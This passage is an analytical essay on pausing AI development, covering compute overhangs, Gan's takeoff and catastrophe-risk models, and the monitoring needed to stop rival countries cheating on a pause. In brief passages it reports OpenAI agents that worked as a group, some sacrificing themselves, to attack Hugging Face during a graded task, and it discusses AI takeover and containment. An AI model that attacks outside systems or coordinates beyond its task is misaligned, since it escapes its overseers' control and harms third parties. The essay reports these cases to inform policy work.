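People sometimes also argue that if they turned down a job, somebody else would take it. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* points out that this argument makes sense only if the person taking the job would be no better at advancing capabilities than their replacement, would make AI safer in ways the replacement would not, and could do nothing more useful in policy. The first two conditions can be hard to meet together, since a talented person is likely to be better at both capabilities and safety work. Much of Carlsmith's uncertainty about joining Anthropic was about whether he could do more good in another job.

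A similar excuse is that another team will soon make the same advance. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* argues that this falls far short of justifying work on capabilities if unaligned AI has more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. "Soon" is also vague. In the example, if publishing an advance six months before a rival brought dangerous AI forward by six months, the field would lose 250 person-years of safety research.

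Christiano was also asked to imagine that his research had turned out bad for the world, and to explain why. He listed five possible reasons, roughly from most to least plausible. The last was that his alignment methods had significantly hastened dangerous AI, perhaps because developers could not profit from powerful systems without them. ChatGPT, trained with the method he had helped to invent, came out the following year. That doesn't prove that his research did more harm than good, but critics now emphasise the harm that Christiano, a careful person, ranked last.

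### The cost of withholding research

If safety research can speed up capabilities, researchers might want to keep some of it secret. *I Would Have Solved Alignment* argues that fear of speeding up capabilities has done far more harm than good. It distinguishes a government slowdown, which applies to careful and careless people alike, from individual decisions to stay out of AI or not to publish, which slow down only the people who already worry about the risk.

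On this account, a safety researcher who withholds ideas makes it harder for colleagues to build on them and prevents the people training the most powerful systems from using them. Researchers may also avoid the most promising topics, because learning how to build a general AI that does what people want involves learning something about how to build general AI. People who stay away from AI companies give them less reason to hire alignment researchers, when there are already too few such jobs for the qualified people who want them.

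The main example is MIRI's policy of keeping most of its results private. Someone who later criticised the policy explained that MIRI's leaders believed their way of thinking was useful for both alignment and capabilities. They feared that if they discussed their work with other alignment researchers, that way of thinking might spread through the community to OpenAI and speed up its work. In hindsight, the critic thought there hadn't been enough evidence for that fear.

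This is an admission of error, but it doesn't show how much harm the error did. As one commenter pointed out, outsiders can't judge the policy without knowing what MIRI kept secret, and the withheld work may not have been useful alignment research. The commenter preferred to decide case by case whether to publish, and said that waiting is clearly right when a researcher has an idea that anyone building general AI would eventually have to discover. If the idea is wrong, withholding it does little harm. If it is right, someone else will publish it sooner or later, and the researcher can then openly discuss its implications for safety.

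That works best for ideas about how AI will work, and less well for tools that other safety researchers could use immediately. In the earlier example, publishing a tool that made all 500 safety researchers 1 percent more productive for ten years would add 50 person-years of research, or about five weeks of work by all 500. Publishing would therefore be worthwhile unless it brought dangerous AI forward by more than five weeks. Most safety results would not bring it forward that much, but RLHF or scaling laws may have.

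Carlsmith thinks parts of the community have been too cautious about speeding up capabilities, though he sees arguments on both sides. *I Would Have Solved Alignment* suggests that this is partly due to loss aversion, since people fear increasing risk more than they value reducing it. Another reason may be that researchers can be blamed for what they publish, but nobody is blamed for a discovery that never happened because two researchers didn't talk.

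### People who think faster AI is good

The Mechanize founders' case doesn't depend on these calculations, because they want AI to automate work as soon as possible. Their disagreement with the rest of the community is partly about what will happen. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, one of them writes that a single AI will probably never be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. He expects AI systems with goals of their own to campaign for legal rights, then get jobs and trade with people. Trade can benefit both sides, so even these unaligned systems might leave humans better off.

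This forecast makes alignment much less urgent, but it depends on AI systems preferring trade to force. It also concerns a single AI. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face acted as a group, and Amodei noted that they sacrificed themselves for the group's success. They came nowhere near overthrowing a government, but many copies of one model acting together could be dangerous even if no single copy was.

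Others put more weight on people alive today. Sevilla, Epoch's director, has put the chance that AI turns out badly for humans at 15 percent, mostly because power might become concentrated or people might gradually lose influence. He still supports faster development. He has written that whether the benefits arrive in ten years or twenty could matter a great deal for some of his older relatives, and that he would not endanger his family and the current generation to slightly reduce the long-term risk. He added that it was not his place to make that decision for everyone.

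Some people who want to slow AI development also want its benefits to come soon. Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* quotes Amodei saying he gets angry when people call him a "doomer". His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

Bostrom shows that concern for existing people can favor launching superintelligence even when the risk is high. He compares it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone now alive will eventually die without some radical advance in medicine. The simplest model in his paper considers only whether launching superintelligence would increase people's life expectancy. Suppose somebody has 40 years left, but would live for 1,400 if superintelligence went well. Launching it raises their expected lifespan at any risk of death below about 97 percent, since a 3 percent chance of 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years.

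Bostrom does not think this makes a 97 percent risk acceptable. The simple model ignores how the benefits would be shared and treats a person's thousandth year as worth as much as their fortieth. In reply to critics, Bostrom also said that, all things considered, he would not endorse a view that counts only existing people, though it might be one part of a better view. Häggström still objected in *Full speed ahead*, reading the paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence and calling that position abhorrent.

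The surgery example also compares superintelligence now with no superintelligence, while most supporters of a pause want to build it later. Carlsmith thinks the benefits of advanced AI do not currently justify the risk of building superintelligence, probably even for someone who cares only about themselves. His reason is that waiting at least a few years would make it safer. In his view, the only good reason to build it now is that someone else might do so first. Someone who thinks the risk is small, or who doubts that waiting would reduce it much, can accept his values and still want to go faster. Someone who gives little weight to future generations might want to go faster even if they accept his estimate of the risk.

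## How fast AI would advance once a pause ended

Carlsmith's case for waiting assumes that a few extra years would make superintelligence safer to build. But if chips and training methods accumulate during those years, companies might rush through the most dangerous stretch of development as soon as the pause ends. How fast they would move can partly be calculated.

### What decides the size of an overhang

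AI Impacts asks how good a model someone could have trained in 2018 with as much compute as was used for GPT-4, which came out in 2023. If that model would have been nearly as good as GPT-4, companies had mostly been waiting for chips, and a company with a large stockpile of them could catch up soon after a pause. If it would have been much worse, GPT-4 also depended on five years of new methods and experience, which a stockpile of chips cannot replace.

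The speed of progress after a pause also matters to a company considering pausing alone. The company would soon recover its lead if its progress jumped back to the old trend, but would stay behind if progress only resumed at the old rate. So the more critics of pauses expect rapid catch-up to undo a pause's effect, the less they should expect a company to lose by pausing.

To judge how much harm a sudden release would do, AI Impacts compares two years of steady progress with two years of no progress followed by the same gains all at once. In the second case, nobody gets any time with the intermediate models.

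### The search for precedents

The researcher who imagined the five-year worldwide ban also looked for real technologies that had leapt forward after an interruption, but found no clear case in several hundred graphs of technological progress.

The closest historical parallel is the land speed record. It rose steadily until 1939, when the Second World War turned factories to other work, and it made little further progress until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and speeds then rose extremely fast for two years, almost back to the old trend. The comparison with AI is imperfect because few people were trying to break the record. If the record had mattered more, somebody might have put a jet engine in a car years earlier.

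The capacity of optical cables also stalled and then caught up with its old trend, but technical difficulties caused the delay, not an outside event. The next generation needed three technical changes at once, and engineers took longer to make them all work.

The example of nuclear power suggests that people don't normally expect an overhang, where a technology catches up to its old trend once restrictions are lifted. Reactors were getting steadily cheaper in the 1960s, until stricter safety rules helped make them much more expensive to build. People who want looser rules hope they would cut costs by a factor of ten, to 1960s levels. Nobody expects reactors to become about a million times cheaper, as they would be if the old trend had continued to today.

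The lack of precedents for a large overhang is only weak evidence about AI. Governments rarely ban a technology for a few years and then lift the ban completely, so there have been few chances for such an overhang to appear. The jet-car case also gives some reason for concern. Jet engines kept improving because other customers wanted them, and AI chips might keep improving during a pause because people would still pay to use existing models.

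### A model of takeoff

Gan has built a mathematical model for estimating the effect of a stockpile. It tracks one leading developer's progress through takeoff, which lasts 18 months if nobody slows it down. The developer uses half its compute for capabilities research, 5 percent for safety research and the rest to serve customers.

Compute doubles every six months, so it quadruples in a year. Research speed rises with the square root of the compute used for research, so four times as many chips make research only twice as fast. Speed also depends on the AI that is helping with the research. For the same compute, research goes ten times as fast at the end of the climb as at the start. In symbols:

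speed of progress = *φ*(*F*) × √(*x* × *K*)

Here *F* is capability, on a scale from 0 at the start of the climb to 1 at the end. *K* is the developer's total compute, *x* is the share it spends on capabilities research, and *φ*(*F*) is how productive research is with an AI of capability *F*. Progress accelerates, so the developer takes about 15 months to reach the halfway point but only three more to reach the end.

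Gan assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe if AI advances without a pause, with half the danger building up month by month from models in use and the other half coming from gains in capability. Three quarters of the danger comes in the second half of the capability scale.

All these numbers are judgments. The 18 months and the 75 percent are the AI Futures Project's example figures. Gan chose the square root, the tenfold speedup and the even split of danger as illustrations. The six-month doubling has some support from a 2022 study, but that study measured the compute developers used to train models, which may not grow at the same rate as a company's total stock of chips. The model is much more useful for finding out which assumptions matter than for forecasting.

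### A 12-month pause, worked through

Suppose the developer stops all capabilities research for a year at the start of the climb, while its stock of chips keeps growing as usual. It then resumes spending half its compute on capabilities research.

1. Compute doubles every six months, and research speed rises with its square root. The developer's research capacity, which is its speed apart from any help from better AI, therefore doubles every 12 months. If capacity is 1 at the start, it is 2^(*t*/12) after *t* months.
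2. Adding up this capacity over an unpaused climb of 18 months gives a total proportional to 2^(18/12) − 1, or 1.83. This is how much research the whole climb takes.
3. When the pause ends, at month 12, capacity has reached 2.
4. The climb therefore ends at the month *T* for which 2^(*T*/12) − 2 = 1.83. The solution is *T* = 23.2.

Without an overhang, the climb would have ended at month 30 after a year's pause. With one, the climb takes about 11 months instead of 18, so the pause delays its end by only 5.2 months. This result does not depend on how strongly AI speeds up its own research, as long as the climb would take 18 months without a pause.

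The same calculation works for pauses of other lengths:

| Pause at the start | Climb ends at month | Climb takes | Second half of the scale takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 18 months | 2.9 months |
| 6 months | 20.4 | 14.4 months | 2.5 months |
| 1 year | 23.2 | 11.2 months | 2.1 months |
| 2 years | 30.5 | 6.5 months | 1.4 months |
| 3 years | 39.6 | 3.6 months | 0.8 months |
| 5 years | 61 | 1 month | 1 week |

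In every row with a pause, AI reaches the top capability level later than it would have without one, so the stockpile never cancels the whole delay. But people get more time with the weakest models and less with the strongest. After a one-year pause, AI at first advances twice as fast as it would have at the same capability, and it is still about 35 percent faster near the top. This shortens the most dangerous stretch, which would have taken almost three months without a pause, by just over three weeks. After a five-year pause, that stretch takes a week.

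The results also depend on how fast compute grows and on the assumption that research speed rises with the square root of compute. If research speed rose in direct proportion to compute, the climb after a one-year pause would take less than nine months. If compute doubled only once a year, the climb would take nearly 14 months.

Even in a slower takeoff, where the climb would take 36 months without a pause, a one-year pause at the start would delay the end by only two months, because the developer would have longer to use its extra chips.

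### The stockpile in Plan A

*Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, published in July 2026 by Forethought, a research group that studies how the world could get through the arrival of very advanced AI, makes a similar calculation for Plan A, the AI Futures Project's plan for a long slowdown. Under Plan A, software progress is held back from about 2030, but the United States and China keep building data centres. Total compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040.

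The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute would make a software-driven takeoff about five times as fast. By that estimate, takeoff would be about 25 times as fast as without the deal if the deal collapsed in 2033, and about 600 times as fast if it collapsed in 2040. In the 2040 case, a year of progress might take less than a day. Gan's square root gives a smaller speedup, with a year of progress taking about five weeks in 2033 and less than four days in 2040.

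A commenter on a forum copy of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objected that some research steps take a fixed amount of time. If an experiment takes a week to produce a result, more chips won't shorten the wait. Suppose a year-long takeoff includes two months of such waits, one after another. A 25-fold speedup would shorten the other ten months to about 12 days, and a 600-fold speedup to half a day, but takeoff would still last at least two months.

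This objection rules out the most extreme numbers unless AI systems can avoid nearly every delay. It is much weaker against a takeoff several times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Another commenter doubted that today's models could drive a very fast takeoff, because they learn difficult new skills only through slow retraining. But the same commenter thought the growing stock of chips was a danger, since some future method might be able to use it.

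How much an overhang matters also depends on how dangerous AI would be without one. As Forethought points out, if an ordinary takeoff were already 99 percent likely to kill everyone, making it faster could hardly raise the risk. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented a fast takeoff and left a 10 percent risk of extinction, a large stockpile could add a danger that would otherwise be absent. People who are very pessimistic about AI therefore have less reason to fear an overhang than people who are moderately worried.

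### If nobody learns anything during the pause

The usual argument for a pause is that safety researchers would use the time well. Gan finds that even if safety research achieved nothing, a one-year pause at the start of the rise in AI capabilities would lower the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, from 75 to about 70 percent.

The pause affects the danger that builds up month by month in two ways. The developer spends an extra year with its first model, but that model is fairly safe, so the wait adds little danger. Afterwards, the larger stock of chips lets the developer move through the more dangerous models faster, so people are exposed to each one for less time. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, where a total of *H* means a probability of 1 − *e*^(−*H*). Without the pause, the total is 1.386. The wait adds 0.028 and the faster progress afterwards removes 0.201, which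 leaves 1.213, a probability of about 70 percent.

A late pause instead raises the chance of catastrophe, because the developer spends the extra year with a much more dangerous model. A pause that starts at month 12.8 leaves the chance unchanged. If the pause starts at month 15, when the developer is about halfway up the scale, the chance rises from 75 to about 83 percent under the same equations.

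In this worst case, then, an early pause helps only because of the overhang. Most people who worry about overhangs would find that very odd, and they can reasonably reject two of the assumptions behind it. One is that the danger ends when the climb in capabilities ends, perhaps because an AI that is still under control at that point could help align its successors. If the strongest models stay dangerous, getting through the weaker ones faster only means more time with the strongest.

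Gan's other, more important assumption is that the danger from new capabilities is proportional to the speed of progress. Doubling the speed then doubles the danger each month, but the same progress takes half as many months, so the total danger stays the same. If doubling the speed more than doubled the monthly danger, faster progress would be more dangerous overall.

Suppose that doubling the speed quadruples the monthly danger from new capabilities. Keeping the risk of an unpaused climb at 75 percent, the equations then give very different results:

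| Pause at the start, with nothing learned | If twice the speed means twice the monthly danger | If it means four times the monthly danger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% |
| 1 year | 70% | 78% |
| 5 years | 59% | Almost 100% |

For a one-year pause, the benefit disappears if doubling the speed makes the monthly danger about three times as large.

Danger might well grow faster than speed, because testers would have less time with each model and, as Belrose warned, might have no trusted older model able to help them. But stronger AI systems might also speed up testing, and nobody knows how these effects balance. Still, the five-year row makes it hard to believe that danger is strictly proportional to speed, because that would mean people who had learned nothing about safety were better off squeezing 18 months of progress into one month.

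According to the table, overhangs are a much greater concern for a five-year pause than for a one-year pause. With a one-year pause, changing the assumption moves the risk by about eight percentage points, which even moderately successful safety research could outweigh. With a five-year pause, the assumption determines whether the pause is useful or disastrous, unless somebody limits the stockpile or learns a great deal in the meantime.

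Changing the other inputs affects the size of the effect more than its direction. If the risk without a pause were 25 percent instead of 75, an early one-year pause in which nothing was learned would lower it by about 2.7 percentage points. If that risk were 75 percent and the climb took 36 months, the reduction would be 2.3 points. If all the danger came from new capabilities and none from models already in use, the pause would not change the risk.

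### Whether chips and methods would keep improving

Gan assumes that compute grows at the same rate whatever governments do. The researcher who looked for precedents doubts that chips would improve as quickly during a pause. AI developers are among the biggest buyers of graphics processors, the chips most often used for AI, and are the only buyers of some more specialised designs. If they couldn't train better models, they might order fewer chips, and chipmakers would spend less on improving them. Investors might lose confidence in AI, and students might choose other careers. Investment could recover quickly once the pause ended, but the supply of skilled people would take longer.

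Demand for chips could also be strong. A pause on training leaves companies free to sell access to their existing models, and some restrictions could encourage them to buy more chips. If a company were limited to using 5 percent of its compute for capabilities research, down from 50 percent, it could recover its earlier speed by owning ten times as many chips. Gan (2026) accepts in *Agreements Have a Clock* that slowing development could change how much companies invest.

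The worked example shows how much this matters for a one-year pause:

| Growth of compute | Climb takes | Climb ends at month |
|---|---|---|
| Normal throughout | 11.2 months | 23.2 |
| Half the normal rate during the pause, then normal | 14.4 months | 26.4 |
| None during the pause, then normal | 18 months | 30 |
| None during the pause, then half the normal rate | 22.5 months | 34.5 |

In the last row, investors lose interest and don't fully return, so a one-year pause delays the end of the climb by more than a year. This is the opposite of what critics fear. This outcome is most plausible if the pause is long and looks likely to become permanent. During a short pause with a fixed end date, companies would have good reason to keep buying chips to be ready to restart.

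Gan's model also leaves out improvements in methods, because the developer does no capabilities research during the pause. A real pause might leave researchers free to work on small models. If within a year they found ways to get four times as much research out of each chip, this gain and the normal growth in compute would together make the developer's research four times as fast as at the start of the pause. The climb would then take 6.5 months instead of 11.2.

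People disagree about how much researchers could discover without large training runs. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A guessed that about 90 percent of progress in methods depends on having large amounts of compute. If that is right and only a tenth of the usual progress continued during the pause, the climb after the pause would take about 10.7 months, and better methods would hardly shorten it.

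Another commenter feared that researchers would find a method efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware, and wanted governments to restrict what researchers may publish and teach. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, replied that such restrictions would probably make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI.

Both guesses could be right, because most progress could depend on scale even if one rare discovery did not. A cap on training runs might then work well for years and suddenly fail.

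### Ways to prevent a jump

A government can let companies restart gradually. In Gan's equations, the developer has four times as much compute after a one-year pause, so it can exactly match the monthly progress it would have made without the pause by using an eighth of its compute for capabilities research instead of half. The advance then takes the full 18 months and ends at month 30. The developer can use the spare compute for safety research or for customers.

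A gradual restart gets harder to enforce the longer the pause lasts. After two years, the right share of chips to allow for capabilities research is about 3 percent. After five, it is about 0.05 percent, so the government has to keep nearly all of companies' chips out of that research. A company that secretly used 5 percent would then advance about ten times as fast as the rules allowed. A gradual restart therefore works well after a short pause, but after a long one it depends on almost perfect enforcement.

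Governments could also agree on an earlier restart date, which would leave a smaller stockpile and make cheating less tempting. In Gan's example, the time a trailing country would need to catch up in secret falls from 12 months at the start of a pause to less than six after two years.

Plan A relies mainly on the threat that each country will destroy the other's data centres if the deal collapses. Each country would also use chips that stop working unless its rival keeps sending them encrypted messages. The AI Futures Project considers the threat less important for rules within one country, which would probably provide only about a year of extra time.

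Forethought doubts that the threat would work. If takeoff lasted only days, the other country might notice the cheating too late, or the cheater might copy its model weights and methods elsewhere before losing its data centres. Carrying out the threat would also be enormously expensive. A country that kept its chip factories and robots could soon rebuild, so its rival would have to destroy those too, and by then they might make up most of the economy.

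Fear of retaliation makes nuclear deterrence work, but here it would undermine the plan, because a country that destroyed its rival's data centres would expect to lose its own. Its government might well join the race instead. Forethought suggests letting reliable AI systems act without human approval to bomb the data centres of a country that breaks the deal. That would remove the hesitation, but it would require trusting AI with weapons during a slowdown meant to give people time to find out whether they can trust it.

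The remaining option is for governments to stop the stockpile of chips from growing. They would ban new data centres and chip factories but let capabilities rise slowly through better software. A participant in the AI Futures Project discussion thought heavy restrictions on chip supply could plausibly gain 15 to 30 years without any direct attempt to stop research.

This has drawbacks too. Developers with plenty of compute can use large models that reason in words people can read, but those with less may need smaller models that reason in strings of numbers nobody can follow. Better software is also easier to steal than a data centre, so it is more likely to reach secret projects.

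Forethought is unsure which approach is safer but leans towards limiting chips first, because that choice is easier to reverse. Governments can build more compute later if they decide they need it, although this takes time. But if they build it first and then find they can't control it, they have to persuade people to destroy some of the most valuable machines in the world.

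## What extra time is worth, and whether rivals would use it

Slowing AI down reduces the risk only if somebody uses the time well. Amodei's main objection to the pause proposals of 2023 was "What would you do with the extra time?" He thought that year's models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He now believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers use it to advance alignment. The public would also get more time to decide how people should use AI.

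This objection applies to only some of the work people wanted time for. In 2023, governments had barely begun to train inspectors or work out how to check one another's data centres. They could have done both without a more capable model to study, and the history of arms control suggests that such work takes many years.

The reply is weaker for theory. Bostrom thinks researchers can develop theoretical frameworks and promising techniques before the systems that matter most exist, but he expects only moderate progress because nobody can test the ideas on those systems. Belrose's account is even less encouraging, since she thought alignment theory had achieved very little before 2020.

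Bostrom warns that people may decide an early pause was pointless and then refuse a later one that would have been useful. The AI Futures Project instead expects early practice to set a precedent and make later pacing easier. No government has imposed a pause on AI, so there is no direct evidence for either view.

### How much safety a year buys

The value of a pause depends on how much danger a month of safety research removes, which nobody has measured. Gan works backwards from the AI Futures Project's illustrative guess that good regulation would cut the chance of catastrophe during takeoff from 75 to about 40 percent, and treats that regulation as equivalent to a one-year pause. A one-year pause would have that effect if each month of ordinary safety research removed 8.3 percent of the remaining danger from every later model, or almost two thirds of it over 12 months.

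In Gan's model, ordinary safety research uses 5 percent of a company's compute. During a pause, the company could add the 50 percent it normally spends on capabilities, giving its safety researchers eleven times as much. Gan assumes they would learn only about 2.2 times as fast, because extra compute doesn't speed up half of their learning, such as what they learn by watching models already in use, and has diminishing returns for the other half. Even so, a 12-month pause of this kind at the start of takeoff cuts the modeled chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent.

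The same equations give the chance of catastrophe for other levels of productivity and other uses of the year. In every case, the company resumes the path it would have followed without a pause, moving through each level of capability at the same pace.

| Productivity of safety research | Pause with all compute serving customers | Pause with 5% of compute on safety | Pause with 55% on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
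| None | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| A quarter of Gan's figure | 71% | 67% | 56% |
| Half of Gan's figure | 67% | 57% | 38% |
| Gan's figure | 57% | 40% | 15% |
| Twice Gan's figure | 40% | 17% | 2% |

By Gan's figure, a company that only served customers during the year would get less than a third of the benefit of one that moved its researchers and chips into safety. The AI Futures Project's simplest option, a temporary pause in which all compute goes to serving customers, would therefore lose most of the benefit a pause could bring. The group would like to add a safety requirement if regulators could enforce one.

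The table also shows that an early pause adds less than one percentage point to the risk of catastrophe even if safety research achieves nothing, because the company spends the year with a model that is not yet very dangerous. To make up for that added risk, a month of research would have to remove only about 0.17 percent of the later danger, a fiftieth of Gan's figure. These numbers leave out the other drawbacks of delay.

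Slowing a company throughout takeoff is riskier than the pause. Gan considers a rule that limits capabilities research to 7.7 percent of compute and sets safety research at 25 percent, which makes takeoff last 30 months instead of 18. If safety research achieves nothing, this raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, to about 80 percent. The delay is a year, as with the pause, but the company spends part of it with its most dangerous models. In ten versions of the model with different assumptions about safety research, limits of this type lower the risk by 15 to 71 percentage points. They seem to do harm only if safety research is close to useless.

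Under a limit on monthly risk, by contrast, the company has to keep going slowly until it has learned enough to stay below the limit, so less productive research leads to a longer delay. In Gan's example, the limit causes a delay of one year if safety research is as productive as he assumes, 25 months if half as productive, and 52 months if a quarter as productive. A government that promised both a low monthly risk and a delay of no more than a year might therefore be unable to keep its promise. Gan calculates that no policy could achieve both if safety research turned out to be less than 57 percent as productive as he assumes.

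### Whether to pause early or late

Waiting at a dangerous level of technology prolongs people's exposure to its dangers. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start from a model in which each level of technology carries a certain danger per year. The total danger from a level is its yearly danger multiplied by the years people spend there, so moving faster reduces it. Stopping forever at a level with any lasting danger makes a catastrophe inevitable. If a shock returned the world to the technology of 1924, people might be safer at first, but they would have to survive the twentieth century's nuclear standoffs again.

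This argument assumes that everything that affects safety speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety improves with time, whatever happens to technology. Speeding up technology can then reduce the chance of survival to zero. A slowdown in AI helps with whatever takes calendar time, such as treaties, laws and long experiments, but not with safety that comes automatically with better technology.

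The 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* concludes that the risk-minimising growth rate is typically above zero and may easily be high. This is a good argument against stopping technology permanently, but a much weaker one against pausing AI for a year before a particularly dangerous step, especially if researchers can learn a lot in that year.

Bostrom and the AI Futures Project both want most of the extra time to come late. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" once researchers have AGI itself to study. He imagines safety research making very rapid progress for weeks or months, then fast progress for about a year, then progress at roughly the earlier pace for several years, and very little after that. In many of his scenarios, the best pause after AGI therefore lasts months or a few years.

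The AI Futures Project similarly argues that going too fast is more dangerous near the end of takeoff, when smarter AI systems could also do more useful work on alignment and governance. It criticises its own proposal for fixed shares of compute because most of the extra time would come while AI was still relatively weak. But it accepts that extra time at that stage can be more valuable if companies are bad at preventing theft, since rivals would have only weaker models to steal during that time.

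Gan varies the start date of the 12-month safety-focused pause to test the case for waiting. If research is equally productive throughout takeoff and its results keep their value, the company should pause immediately, even if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end. The earlier researchers learn something, the more models it can protect people from.

If productivity stays constant but half of the early knowledge becomes useless as models change, the best time to start the pause moves to month two, and waiting until then gains almost nothing. Waiting clearly helps only if later research is much more productive and early knowledge also goes out of date. In that case, the best time to start is just after month nine, and the pause lowers the risk by 48 percentage points instead of 45. At month nine, AI has made less than a fifth of the progress from automating coding to surpassing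 the top human experts, so even this pause starts much earlier than the one Bostrom recommends.

Much of the difference comes from what happens to the strongest model during the pause. Gan assumes that it stays in use and remains dangerous, which is why pausing near the end of takeoff can raise the risk. Bostrom wants researchers to study the system under controlled conditions before anyone deploys it widely. A late pause would add very little danger if they could keep the system fully contained, but that is a lot to assume of a system close to superintelligence. The OpenAI agents were working on a graded task when they attacked Hugging Face, which suggests that keeping a model off the market isn't enough to contain it.

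How long a pause should last also depends on how productive safety work is, but more productive work doesn't always justify a longer pause. Bostrom's simplest timing model calculates when launching superintelligence would maximise the life expectancy of people alive today. If the initial risk is 50 percent and safety work removes 1 percent of the remaining risk each year, the best choice in the model is to launch immediately, because waiting achieves too little. If safety work removes 10 percent a year, the best wait is 9.4 years. The wait falls to 3.9 years at 50 percent a year and to one year at 99 percent, because researchers finish most of the work quickly.

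People who value future generations would usually want to wait longer. In the 10 percent case, launching at the time given by the formula still carries a 19 percent chance of killing everyone.

### What a rival could do with a year

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States is four to eight months ahead of China in AI, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Chinese companies make much of their progress by using algorithms that Americans discovered and by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If the Americans stopped, Chinese companies would soon have less left to copy.

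In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan turns this into an equation. A country that is behind advances through its own research, at a steady rate in the simplest version, and by copying a fixed fraction of the remaining gap each month. If *u* is the ratio of copying to its own research when the leader stops, then:

catch-up time ÷ lead = (1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) ÷ *u*

With no copying, the ratio is 1, so a six-month lead lasts six months. For a six-month lead to last a year, *u* has to be about 3.9, which means copying supplies 80 percent of the follower's progress. In Gan's full model, where research speeds up over time, the figure is 81 percent. The required share falls as the lead grows, from 94 percent for a four-month lead to 58 percent for an eight-month lead. Nobody has directly measured how much of the follower's progress comes from copying, so these figures mainly show what the AI Futures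 Project's two estimates imply together.

If copying matters this much, better security is one of the best ways to gain time for a pause. Halving the rate of copying would give the leader almost 15 months instead of 12, while cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter would give the leader 13.5. The AI Futures Project says American companies are far from able to protect their models from a determined government. Racing ahead might therefore give China superhuman AI soon after the United States had it. Slowing down while rushing to improve security could even leave the United States with a larger lead when it mattered.

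A leader that paused alone might still reduce the risk a great deal. In Gan's two-country model, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race. It falls to 29 percent if the leader alone pauses for a year and does safety research, and to 27 percent if both do. On these numbers, the rival's cooperation adds little to a one-year pause. But Gan assumes that the danger ends everywhere once either country completes its takeoff, perhaps because the winner uses its AI to protect the world. If the follower still has to go through its own takeoff, the leader's safety work reduces the risk much less. For a two-year pause by both countries, this change raises the chance of catastrophe from 7 to 79 percent.

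A racing rival also weakens the case for slowing down near the end of takeoff. Gan examines two policies that cause most of their delay then, a limit on monthly risk and a rule that makes companies use older models for AI research. The risk from the leader's own AI falls from 75 percent to 65 percent under the limit and 68 percent under the rule. But both policies give the follower time to catch up while both countries have very dangerous systems, and the worldwide risk rises from 80 percent to 97 percent under the limit and 87 percent under the rule. Capping capabilities research at 5 percent of compute, with 25 percent for safety, spreads the delay more evenly and lowers the worldwide risk to 41 percent.

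The AI Futures Project would let the United States speed up again if China were about to take the lead. This would avoid the worst of these outcomes but end the slowdown at the stage when the group most wants one.

Rivals may use the extra time even if they know that racing is a bad idea. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that if the market for AGI is large enough, companies race even when they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Their model is about companies, but governments could be in a similar position.

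### Why a pause between rivals gets harder to keep

If both countries pause, the gap between their best models stays the same, but both keep adding chips, so a country that starts cheating after two years has much more compute than one that starts on the first day. In Gan's example, the follower would need less than half as long to catch up in secret if it waited the two years. The leader would have to discover the cheating and restart its own development within that time.

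Gan then asks how much monitoring would make cheating unattractive. On an arbitrary scale, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it succeeds, but 1.0 if its rival discovers the cheating in time and restarts. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery reaches 32 percent.

Keeping that chance at 32 percent takes more and more monitoring as the time available shrinks. Each country gains 1.5 by pausing instead of racing, so neither will agree to monitoring that costs it more than that:

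| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring, per country | Gain from pausing, before that cost | Can the pause hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.5 | Just |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 1.5 | No |

The cost exceeds the gain from month 18.9, when the follower needs 6.9 months to catch up. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause could hold until at least month 31.8. If it cost twice as much, the countries would never agree to pause. If the leader needed two months to restart, the agreement would end at month 10.9. Work on verification before a pause could therefore determine whether one is possible.

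The countries could also agree to do equal amounts of safety research and let inspectors check it. This would make the pause safer, and therefore more valuable to both countries. In Gan's example, it extends the pause to month 25.5. Slowing the growth of compute would also help, because the growing stock of chips shortens the catch-up time. If compute doubled every three months instead of every six, the pause could hold only until month 10.9.

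Even where the pause holds, monitoring in this example is a weak safeguard. It makes cheating worse on average than complying, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed about 68 percent of the time. Reducing that to 10 percent at the start of the pause would take about six times as much monitoring, which would cost each country 5.2, far more than either gains by pausing.

An agreement between near equals is harder still. A follower that is six months behind, has as much compute as the leader and doesn't need to copy it would catch up in 4.4 months. At Gan's standard monitoring cost, such a pause could not begin. Plan A includes a five-year pause from 2035, when the two countries might be much closer than they are now. That pause would need much better monitoring than in Gan's main example, or stronger penalties than a return to racing.

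The exact months are not very reliable, because Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring to illustrate the argument. Gan may also exaggerate the temptation to cheat by assuming that a rival wins decisively once it passes the leader's frozen models. In the main example, a leader that noticed nothing and restarted on schedule after three years would still finish takeoff first. The general point is more reliable: as long as compute keeps growing, a secret project can catch up sooner each year, even though the gap between the two countries' best models looks unchanged.

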